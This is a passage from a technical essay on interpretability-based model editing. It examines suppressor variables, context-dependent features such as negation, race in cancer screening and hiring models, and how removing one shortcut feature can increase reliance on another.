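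Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested many of the methods on 100 artificial datasets of small images. The left side of each image contained the signal that distinguished the two classes. A distracting pattern covered part of that signal and also appeared in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed. The Pattern method and its relatives scored almost perfectly when the signal was strong, but the test favours them because the data were linear and a feature counted as important only if it was associated with the class.

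Wilming and colleagues also describe two ways a doctor could misread such a result. A doctor who sees that sex matters to a model may conclude that sex affects the disease. Another, who knows that it doesn't, may conclude that the model is untrustworthy. The second doctor is in the position of an overseer, and more medical knowledge makes the second mistake more likely.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using different training sets. In one set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a shortcut. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help identify the animal but partly covered the picture, and a good model might learn to subtract it. A third set had no watermarks.

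On test images with a watermark, five attribution methods gave the marked area about twice the average importance, whichever training set the network had learned from. The difference between the shortcut and balanced sets explained at most 3 percent of the variation in that importance. The results were similar for networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods were mostly responding to how conspicuous the watermark was. This is evidence against suppression as the main reason for misleading attributions, at least for images.

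An overseer still could not tell from these attributions which networks needed correcting. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the networks trained on the shortcut scored 92 on images like those they were trained on but 79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced images scored about 89 on all three kinds. Clark and colleagues argue that "correcting" a network that uses the watermark only to subtract it would be unnecessary and might reduce its accuracy. However, they didn't delete anything or show that the networks trained on balanced images were subtracting the watermark.

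### Are these attributions mistakes?

Researchers disagree about whether a high score for a suppressor is an error. Janzing and colleagues say it isn't, because they distinguish causes inside the computer from causes outside it. X₂ has a large weight, so a high score describes the model correctly, regardless of how X₂ relates to the answer.

Haufe and colleagues reply that people rarely want a description of the model for its own sake. They want to find shortcuts, make discoveries or decide what to change, all of which require knowing how the features relate to the answer. The same weights that cancel noise in correlated features would combine separate pieces of evidence if the features were independent, so nobody can interpret the weights without knowing about the data.

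Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the features, depends on the use. They compared an interventional version, which breaks the correlations between known and unknown features, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, with an observational version, which keeps them. The interventional version found more effective ways for rejected loan applicants to lower the risk a model assigned to them. The observational version was better at finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response.

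The choice between these versions is still in dispute, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), but settling it wouldn't solve the problem of suppressors, because SHAP credits X₂ under either one, as the table shows. Martin and Haufe propose a third version, which treats the other features as if someone had set their values. It gives the breakfast no importance and credits its usefulness to the glucose reading that the breakfast corrects. But computing this version requires knowing the causal diagram, which an overseer tends to lack.

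For someone editing a model, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Janzing and colleagues are right that an ablation score predicts how much the output will change. An overseer who reads it that way still has to find out whether the change would be an improvement. Haufe and colleagues are right about how people tend to read such scores, and their position suggests checking whether a feature is associated with the answer before asking anyone to judge it. In the ambiguous set of biographies, a pronoun feature would be strongly associated with the label, while a pure suppressor would not.

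Whether suppressors survive depends on the editing procedure. SHIFT keeps any feature that doesn't reach the overseer's list, so screening out features with no association with the answer would protect suppressors. A procedure that keeps only the features that pass the screen would delete them all. Wilming and colleagues suggest selecting the features that are both influential and associated with the answer. That list is sensible to show a doctor, but keeping only those features would remove the suppressors.

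Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the answer, so the screen will often be less clear-cut than in the examples. Martin and Haufe add that looking at one feature at a time misses features that carry information only in combination, which the next section covers. (Their printed example is the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1, but each of those variables does predict the product. The point holds if the values are −1 and 1.)

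### Suppressors in language models

The clear demonstrations of suppressors so far come from equations, simulated data and simple classifiers, and nobody seems to have identified one among the learned features of a language model. There is some reason to expect them, because a model that represents more features than it has neurons can't make all their directions perpendicular. A later layer that reads one feature will pick up a little of others, and it could reduce this error by subtracting them.

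The closest evidence concerns probes, the linear classifiers that researchers train to find a concept's direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how a probe trained to separate true from false statements can miss the truth direction. If the model represents another feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from that feature. This tilt has the same function as the weight on X₂.

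Haufe and colleagues had earlier distinguished filters from patterns in brain imaging, and the distinction applies here. A filter is the direction that best reads out a concept, and a pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. In the noisy example, the filter is proportional to (1, −1.01) and the pattern to (1, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the distinction to explain why the best direction for detecting a concept in a language model may not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) likewise gives a theory of why probes fitted by ordinary least squares find directions that fail when someone intervenes on them, and includes Llama-2-7B as one of its cases.

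This matters to an overseer who uses a probe to decide which direction to remove, because part of that direction may serve only to cancel something else. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) recommends using the pattern to specify a concept. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species, its results improved steadily as the chosen direction moved from the filter towards the pattern. But researchers fit these directions themselves, so the results show that cancelling interference helps someone who reads a model's activations from outside, but not whether the model's later layers also cancel it.

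## Features whose meaning depends on context, and features on the causal path

A suppressor can improve a prediction even though changing the suppressor in the world would not change the right answer. The word "not" is also a weak predictor of the answer by itself, but adding it to a sentence or removing it often changes the right answer.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In their 2022 paper on spurious features in language, Joshi and colleagues separate "not" from irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, with two probabilities that they borrow from Pearl's work on causation. For a feature X with the value x, and a label y, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

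PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Y(X = x) is the label that an example would have had if someone had set X to x. PN is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. PS is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Both depend on the rest of the text. Even a film title can affect the label in some sentences, such as one that compares a new film with "Titanic". Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts.

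The two probabilities give four combinations:

| | Low sufficiency | High sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Low necessity | A director's name | One of several sentences of praise |
| High necessity | "Not" | The only word of praise in a short review |

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so both features in the left column count as spurious, but only the director's name is irrelevant. The word "not" is a context-dependent feature, meaning that it is necessary for the right answer but settles it only together with other words. An overseer who asks whether each feature settles the answer will reject both, but will keep "not" if they ask instead whether changing the feature could change the answer.

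Joshi and colleagues estimated PN for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They masked a feature, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the new sentences themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 examples, so the first two figures are rough, but the contrast with punctuation is clear.

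Word overlap can be necessary for entailment, but it isn't sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same words as the second sentence, but the original sentence doesn't entail it.

One of their artificial tasks shows how little correlations reveal about such features. Each input is a row of ten symbols. The label is 1 if the first two symbols match or if the symbol 2 is present, but not if both are true. When the data are balanced, the presence of a 2 is uncorrelated with the label on its own but determines it once the first two symbols are known. It therefore passes both statistical tests for a suppressor. Only a causal account of the task can distinguish the 2 from a feature like a patient's breakfast, because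 removing the 2 always changes the right answer, whereas changing what a patient ate doesn't change whether they have diabetes.

The same task exposes a weakness in the definition of sufficiency. Adding a 2 to any row labelled 0 changes the label to 1, so PS is 1 and, by the formula, the symbol isn't spurious. PS ignores the rows already labelled 1, where adding a 2 would change the label. PN is more useful than PS to an overseer.

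### Removing and balancing in older models

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing a necessary feature. They trained RoBERTa-large, a text model from 2019, on inference data in which the feature and the label were independent, then erased the feature from the model's representations. The erasing method repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and projects out the direction that the classifier uses.

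After about 300 rounds, overlap had become hard to read from the representations, and accuracy had dropped sharply on the hardest pairs, those with high overlap and no entailment. Average accuracy fell less. Erasing negation had little effect on accuracy for many rounds, then caused a sudden drop. For comparison, the researchers had added "!!" to a quarter of the examples, nearly all of them labelled neutral. Erasing it had no significant effect on accuracy.

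This edit is less precise than SHIFT's. Its 300 rounds can remove 300 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from removing unrelated information. The punctuation result makes it unlikely that this explains the whole loss.

Balancing the training data keeps the feature and removes only its correlation with the label. A model trained only on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it, but a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had never predicted the label in its training. The two kinds of pairs require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

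Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a linear classifier could read each feature after four kinds of debiasing. Their measure is how many times shorter a description of the feature becomes when the model's representation is available. For overlap, it rose from 3.5 before debiasing to between 3.6 and 4.7 afterwards, so the feature became slightly easier to read. For punctuation, it fell from 47.6 to 10.2 and 14.7 under two of the methods but barely changed under the other two. Their explanation for overlap and negation is that a model must still represent "not" to understand "not good". A negation feature in a well-trained model therefore doesn't give an overseer evidence of a shortcut.

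### The same distinction in current language models

Researchers still disagree about whether negation and overlap are relevant to the task. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) treats negation words as the most prominent bias in sentiment analysis and overlap as the most prominent in inference. Its method balances the data without deleting anything, which is safer, judging by the evidence from RoBERTa.

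*UNMASK* directly tests what a judge would delete. Its researchers showed the language model GPT-4o unlabeled examples and asked for surface patterns that were not essential to the task. For inference, the model listed overlap and negation. For film reviews, it listed words such as "stupid" and "excellent", even though these are highly relevant to sentiment.

The researchers then erased the directions for these patterns from smaller models. BERT lost about 15 points of accuracy on inference. RoBERTa-base lost only about two points on a related test set. On pairs built to have complete overlap, however, it became better at rejecting pairs without entailment, while its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from above 97 percent to 59. With the overlap direction erased, it seems to have leaned towards answering "not entailed". On film reviews, erasing the directions for sentiment words lowered BERT's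 accuracy from 92.1 to 72.2 percent in a single run.

*UNMASK* caught the mistake about reviews in a further step, in which a language model rewrote each text to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. Rewriting reviews without the listed sentiment words changed BERT's predictions by less than one point, so none of those words counted as a shortcut. Rewriting sentences without negation words did change the predictions, and *UNMASK* concludes that negation is a shortcut, "logically independent" of the right answer.

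That only appears to contradict Joshi and colleagues, because the two edits are different. Joshi and colleagues replaced "not" with whatever fitted, which usually changed the meaning. *UNMASK* looked for a paraphrase that kept the meaning, such as "will stay the same" for "will not grow". The word "not" can be removed as long as the new wording preserves the reversal of meaning. The paraphrases were hard to get right. In 5 of the 50 that a person checked, the new wording narrowed or softened the original, for example from "never" to "rarely". An overseer who deletes a negation feature can't choose whether to remove the word or its meaning unless the model represents them separately.

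Current models often make the opposite error and give "not" too little weight. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases. The figure was about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models made this error more often when they were more confident in the original answer.

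Yoon and colleagues also removed negation from a model that had used it correctly. In Gemma 3-12B, "not" shifts the activations before the answer in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting that direction brought back the original answer, which "not" had made wrong, in up to 48.6 percent of cases. This comes close to showing, in a much newer model, that ablating a context-dependent feature does the damage Joshi and colleagues predicted.

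*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports similar evidence from arithmetic problems. Suppressing single words that the model itself had judged necessary lowered accuracy in every setting, and suppressing inert words raised it. Choosing words by influence alone lowered accuracy the most, probably because the most influential word is often one of the numbers. SHIFT also ranks its candidates by influence, so the outcome depends on how the overseer uses the list.

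### Mediators that look like side topics

A feature can also be necessary because it is a mediator, meaning that the evidence affects the answer through it. An overseer may not recognise such a feature, because the text it responds to can seem to be about a different subject.

In the computation graph, the classifier of nurses and professors may recognise many nurses through a feature for hospital settings. The feature's most active passages might describe wards, visiting hours and fundraising for a new clinic. An overseer who reads them could judge the feature irrelevant, because a workplace isn't a profession and professors of medicine work in hospitals too. Both points are true of the data graph, but they don't show how the classifier uses the feature.

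Here is a small example with invented weights. Let P measure what a biography says about hospital workplaces, T what it says about nursing tasks, and G how strongly a pronoun feature responds. H is the hospital feature, and a higher score means "nurse":

H = P + 0.5T + 0.2G

score = H + 0.4T + 0.6G

Workplaces affect the score only through H. Tasks affect it by 0.4 directly and 0.5 through H, for a total of 0.9. Gender has a total effect of 0.8. The table shows the effects that remain after each edit.

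| Edit | Effect of workplaces | Effect of tasks | Effect of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Delete the hospital feature | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Delete the pronoun feature | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Deleting the hospital feature blocks all the evidence from workplaces and more than half of the evidence from tasks, but removes only a little of the gender effect. Gender therefore now counts for one and a half times as much as tasks, whereas before it counted for slightly less. Deleting the pronoun feature alone would have removed the whole gender effect, including the part that passed through the hospital feature.

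Retraining could raise the weight on tasks back to 0.9, but it could not help the model identify a nurse whose biography mentions only the ward where she works, unless another feature carried that information. Checking whether a feature is associated with the answer can flag a suppressor, but it would miss the problem here because the hospital feature is strongly associated with being a nurse.

Real features can carry misleading labels of this kind. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined features of Gemma-2-2B on hospital notes. One had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", derived from general text, but in the notes it was active on heart valve replacements. Another had a label about highway development but responded to terms for blood vessels and blood flow, such as "bypass". An overseer who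 edited a medical model using the public labels would probably delete both. Ahsan and Wallace rewrote the labels from clinical text, but they didn't test the effect of deleting these two features.

In the work on negation, Yoon and colleagues swapped parts of the model's internal signals between the ordinary and the negated question to trace how "not" affects the answer. Very little of the effect went straight from "not" to the final position, where the model forms its answer. Most went first to words such as "the capital of", in early layers, and from there to the final position in the middle layers. Someone inspecting the activations at "the capital of" would expect to find information about capitals, and could easily miss that these activations also steer the model away from the obvious answer.

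Further on, some neurons promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris" when the question is about Spain. Resetting the most important of these components to their values for the ordinary question moved the model back towards the original answer more than resetting random ones did. An overseer might still take the promotion of "Paris" for noise or a bias towards France, and it is partly a bias, since models tend to fall back on the same few alternatives.

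### Race in cancer screening

A feature can be needed for one task but not for another. Race is the clearest example, because researchers have tested both keeping it and removing it.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the risk of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history normally raises a person's risk, but patients don't always know their family history and doctors don't always ask. Black participants had slightly more colorectal cancer than White participants, but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9 against 8.4 percent) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2 against 4.4 percent).

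A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer within ten years by 1.74 for White participants and by 0.98 for Black participants, so it did not help predict a Black patient's risk. Zink and colleagues then fitted one model without race and one that included race and let the weight on family history vary by race. The table shows the odds of cancer from each model, with other inputs equal, relative to a White participant who reported no family history.

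| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race uses a single weight for family history, which is too low for one group and too high for the other. It also underestimates Black participants' risk overall. Of the people it placed in the riskier half, 66.1 percent were Black, compared with 74.4 percent for the model with race. Deleting race would therefore have moved some Black patients out of the half more likely to get screening. Including race improved overall accuracy only slightly, raising the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, from 0.606 to 0.613.

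Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to poorer recording of family history, but that explains only part of their results. Suppose 8.4 percent of Black participants had a family history and only 5.9 percent reported it. Counting the other 2.5 percent as having no history would lower the odds ratio only from 1.74 to about 1.7. For it to fall to 0.98, some of the reported histories would also have to be wrong, or family history would have to matter less for another reason. The missing histories would also raise the risk of the "no history" group by only about 2 percent, while the model's estimate was 38 percent. Most of that increase presumably reflects unmeasured causes. Zink and colleagues mention access to care, screening and the environment, though the result held when they added income, education and insurance to the model.

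In this model, race changes how another input affects the prediction, and it also stands in for causes that nobody recorded. We don't need to know exactly how much each role contributes to justify keeping race as a predictor, but we do need to know this to justify expecting it to work in another hospital.

### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models that screen job applicants. They gave each model pairs of résumés that differed only in the race or gender they suggested, usually through the name. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models treated the pairs almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12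 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

They then edited the models internally. For race and for gender, they found the direction u that separates the average activations of the two groups, and moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This reduced every difference to below 2.5 points, and typically to below 1. It also worked when the only clue was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Howard University, which is historically Black, or nearby Georgetown. The choice of constant mattered, because setting the direction to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

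The side effects seemed small. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 percent.

Neither measure shows whether the edited models choose better or worse employees. They could choose worse ones if gender changes how a recruiter should read something else on a résumé. For example, a two-year gap might usually mean parental leave for one group and unemployment for another. A model without gender would have to treat the gaps alike, much as the cancer model had to treat family histories alike. Karvonen and Marks had no data on job performance, so their experiment could not have detected whether this led to worse choices.

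### What differs between the two tasks

A high probability of necessity (PN) is a good reason to keep a feature, but a low PN isn't enough reason to remove one. Changing the entry for race on a medical form would not change whether a patient gets cancer, so its PN is zero, as it is for the name on a résumé. PN therefore doesn't explain why race should be kept in one model and removed from the other.

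The tasks have other causal differences. The cancer model predicts an event that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the prediction, and race is related to that event through causes missing from the data. In the hiring test, the researchers gave both résumés in each pair identical qualifications, so race and gender added no information about how qualified the applicants were. One of the main inputs in the cancer data also means something different in each group, whereas the paired résumés were designed so that everything in them means the same thing across groups. A real pool of applicants might resemble the cancer data more than the test does.

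The consequences of a high score differ too. Putting more Black patients in the high-risk group means more screening for a population with higher rates of the disease. In hiring, a higher score for one candidate lowers the chances of others, and a developer may decide that race should not count even if it were predictive.

A language model in a hospital can encounter both situations. Ahsan and Wallace wanted to remove the influence of race only where it was irrelevant, for example when a model searches one patient's notes for evidence of a condition. They didn't try to make their models ignore race entirely, because that can also discard relevant clinical facts. Their approach worked fairly well in a simple task, in which Gemma-2-2B invented patients with cocaine abuse. Deleting one race feature reduced the share of these patients who were Black from 88 percent to 46 percent.

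On real notes, deleting seven to nine race features changed the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" by less than 3 percent and left most of the bias in place. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in harder tasks race may be spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, an overseer who wanted to remove race would have to delete features for those concepts too, and might block the evidence for a diagnosis along with the bias.

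### Objections to using race at all

Many doctors and researchers reject race as an input even where it improves predictions. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* sets out their main concerns. Using race in a model means judging individuals by the average of a group, which can amount to profiling. Race is also a social category whose links with health largely reflect racism and inequality, and putting it in a formula can make it look like a biological one.

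*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that the formula for kidney function raised the estimates for Black patients by about 16 percent, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. The higher estimates made diseased kidneys look healthier, and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Race was included in the formula because of this mistaken causal assumption, so keeping a feature is no safer by default than deleting it.

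Such cases have changed practice. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) counts at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed these inputs from the calculators for kidney function, lung function, some cardiovascular risks and vaginal birth after a caesarean. The paper also notes that algorithms can worsen or reduce disparities whether or not they include race.

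The objection to judging individuals by averages also applies to the cancer model, and better accuracy doesn't answer it. But a model without race also uses an average for Black patients, blending their family histories with the better-recorded histories of White patients. The strongest argument against removing race is that the patients this is meant to protect would be the ones to lose screening.

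Measuring whatever race stands in for would address both concerns. To look for it, *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes collecting individual characteristics that might explain the differences between groups, fitting models that use these instead of the demographic variable, and comparing them with the demographically adjusted models on the original population and a new one. The paper tries this on lung function data from Britain and the United States. For colorectal cancer, the equivalent would be to record family history properly and find out what accounts for the unexplained 38 percent.

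## What a model relies on after a feature is removed

After race is removed from a cancer model, the model must still score every patient from the remaining inputs. Premises 4 and 5 of the overseer's argument are that deleting a feature removes only what its label describes, and that the model then relies on what the developer intended. Either premise can be false even if the overseer was right to call the feature spurious.

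### One training case, two possible worlds

Khani and Liang constructed an example in which premise 4 holds by design. The spurious feature contains no information that the core features lack, and deleting it leaves the core features untouched. There are two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the right answer is

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a constant. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Infinitely many sets of weights fit this case. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models.

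Without s, the only way to fit the case is a weight of 2 on z₁, and z₂ gets 0. The sum of squares is 4. With s available, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s also fits, and the sum of squares is only 2. Substituting the definition of s gives

z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

So the model has an implied weight of α on z₂, although z₂ was zero in its only training case. The true weight is 2. Deleting s and retraining changes the implied weight from α to 0, which raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4.

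The table gives predictions for a new case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, where the right answer is 4.

| Model | Value of s | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without s | not used | 2 | 4 |
| With s, α = 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| With s, α = −3 | −2 | −1 | 25 |

Deleting s quadruples the squared error if α is 1 and cuts it by 84 percent if α is −3. But the training case and the trained weights are the same for both values of α, so an overseer could not tell the two models apart by inspecting them.

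With more core features, deleting s can help some people and hurt others. Suppose there are three core features, each with a true weight of 2, and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. From the same kind of training case, the model with s gets implied weights of 2, 2 and −2, and the model without it gets 2, 0 and 0. Deleting s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

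### Balanced data

Khani and Liang prove that collecting data in which the spurious feature and the answer are unrelated doesn't settle whether to delete the feature. In their example, the answer is y = z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training cases are (1, 0, 0, 0), where y is 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), where y is 0. Since s is 1 in both, it doesn't distinguish the two answers. Training still gives s a weight of 1/3, because this allows smaller weights on z₁ and z₂.

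The first two test cases below are theirs, and the third follows from the same weights.

| Test case | s | Right answer | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Deleting s improves the predictions in the first two rows and worsens the one in the third. The first and third rows have the same s and the same right answer, so no statistic computed from s and y could differ between them. Whether deleting s helps depends on how the core features vary where the model will be used, and an overseer who looks only at the spurious feature has no information about that.

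### Deleting one of two shortcuts

Suppose there are two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and the true weights on the three core features are all 2. The single training case again has z₁ = 1, with z₂ and z₃ both zero. With both spurious features available, the model gives a weight of 2/3 to each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. If an overseer deletes s₂ and retrains, the weights on z₁ and s₁ each rise to 1.

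The model now relies on s₁ 50% more than before. Its implied weight on z₂ moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2, while its implied weight on z₃ improves from −2 to 0.

If the overseer deletes s₂ without retraining the model, the weight on s₁, the shortcut the overseer missed, stays at 2/3, but the model predicts 4/3 instead of 2 on its training case. Retraining, which is optional in SHIFT, corrects that prediction by increasing the weight on s₁.

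### Lipstick and toxic comments

Khani and Liang looked for the same effects in real data. They trained two small neural networks on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to detect lipstick, and repeated this 50 times. Only one network received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings. The table gives shares and accuracies in percent.

| Group | Share of people | With earrings label | Without it |
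|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Deleting the label lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised accuracy for the smallest group by nearly 26 points. The overall loss depends on how common each group is. If all four groups were equally common, deleting the label would raise average accuracy from 73.3 to 77.6 percent.

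To test whether removing hair colour made the network rely more on earrings, they compared this network with one that also had a label for hair colour. They measured reliance on earrings by counting a photograph as correct only if the network got it right whichever value the earrings label took. This lowered accuracy by 15.4 points with the hair colour label and 16.8 points without it. Accuracy for people with earrings only was 37.0 percent with the hair colour label and 33.3 percent without it. Removing hair colour therefore increased reliance on earrings slightly.

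Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms with a placeholder and trained toxicity classifiers on 500 labelled comments. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 89.0 percent, but the effect on toxic comments was much larger for some groups. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on harmless ones and falling by 40 points on toxic ones, so the edited classifier would wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about gay people but miss many more abusive ones.

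Some of that 40-point fall may not be a real loss. For example, raters had labelled "username is gay" as toxic, and a classifier that disagrees with them is arguably better. But Khani and Liang also found comments that were toxic with one identity term and harmless with another. In those comments, the term is a context-dependent feature like "not", and a classifier needs it to judge the comment properly.

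These experiments used very little training data. In a third experiment, the network had to read the left of two handwritten digits, and the right one usually matched it. Adding a label for the right digit during training made less difference as the number of examples grew, because more data leave fewer core features undetermined. The warning therefore applies most strongly to fine-tuning on small, narrow datasets.

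### Why fixing one shortcut can expose another

Image researchers found this problem independently. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars, in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture also contains a background and an object, such as an alley with a fire hydrant or a forest road with a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95 percent of the training pictures. Li and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other.

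They also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures raised a standard network's accuracy on cartons by 40 points. The rise was 52 points for a network trained on restyled pictures to reduce its reliance on texture. The evidence is mixed, though, because the watermark lowered accuracy across all classes by 17.3 points for that network and 26.7 points for the standard one.

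In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out exactly when fixing one shortcut hurts in a linear model. Each feature adds its strength to the score if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The model answers correctly if the total score is positive. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and the object 1.

| Picture | Nothing removed | Object removed | Both removed |
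|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object both fit | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only the object misleads | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When only the background misleads, removing the object turns a right answer into a wrong one. The background's strength hasn't changed, but the car and the object together outweighed it, and the car alone does not. In Khani and Liang's example, by contrast, retraining increased the weight on the remaining shortcut. An overseer can avoid that increase by not retraining, but ablation alone can still remove a feature that was offsetting a misleading one.

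The lowest score in the table still rises with each removal, from −1.5 to −0.5 to 1. Alavi proves that this always happens in the model, so removing shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst group, whatever it does to the other groups. Removing only some of the shortcuts is enough if the core feature is stronger than all the remaining ones combined.

Alavi tested this on photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark usually matched the species. Alavi edited the training pictures, for example by giving birds random backgrounds, but did not edit the network's internal features. Correcting for the background alone lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark alone lowered it from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy in the worst group rose from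 66.5 percent to 93.4 percent with the background correction, 85.8 percent with the watermark correction, and 98.2 percent with both.

In a harder test with eight artificial shortcuts, fixing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Redundancy also made the shortcuts hard to detect. Changing one rarely altered a prediction because the other seven outweighed it, and a test that counted changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs. An overseer who ablates one feature at a time and watches for changed answers could miss features the model relies on for the same reason.

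Alavi also measured the damage from edits that removed more than they should. When 5 percent of the background edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class without changing the label, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. The network learned to use the bird less because it could still use the watermark. With both shortcuts fixed, it tolerated more bad edits. A few failures of premise 4 can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if a shortcut remains.

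### Proxies

A deleted concept can also persist through proxies, which are features correlated with it. In the smallest example, s is a combination of z₁ and z₂, so a model without s can reproduce its full influence by using weights of 2 and α.

Khani and Liang rely on this to recover lost accuracy. They use the model with the spurious feature to label many unlabelled examples, then train a model without the feature on those labels. On the lipstick task, this gave 83.2 percent accuracy overall and kept accuracy at 58.7 percent for people with earrings only. In the linear example, the new model gives the same predictions as the old one. This helps if α is 1, but if α is −3 it preserves the error the overseer wanted to remove.

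Other proxies are part of the task itself. Suppose 80 percent of the nurses in a collection are women and 80 percent of the professors are men. Anyone who knows only a person's profession can then guess their gender correctly 80 percent of the time. An edit to a model's activations could not lower that figure to 50 percent without removing information about profession. So if a classifier can still predict gender from the activations after the edit, the edit has not necessarily failed.

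### Probes that find more than the concept

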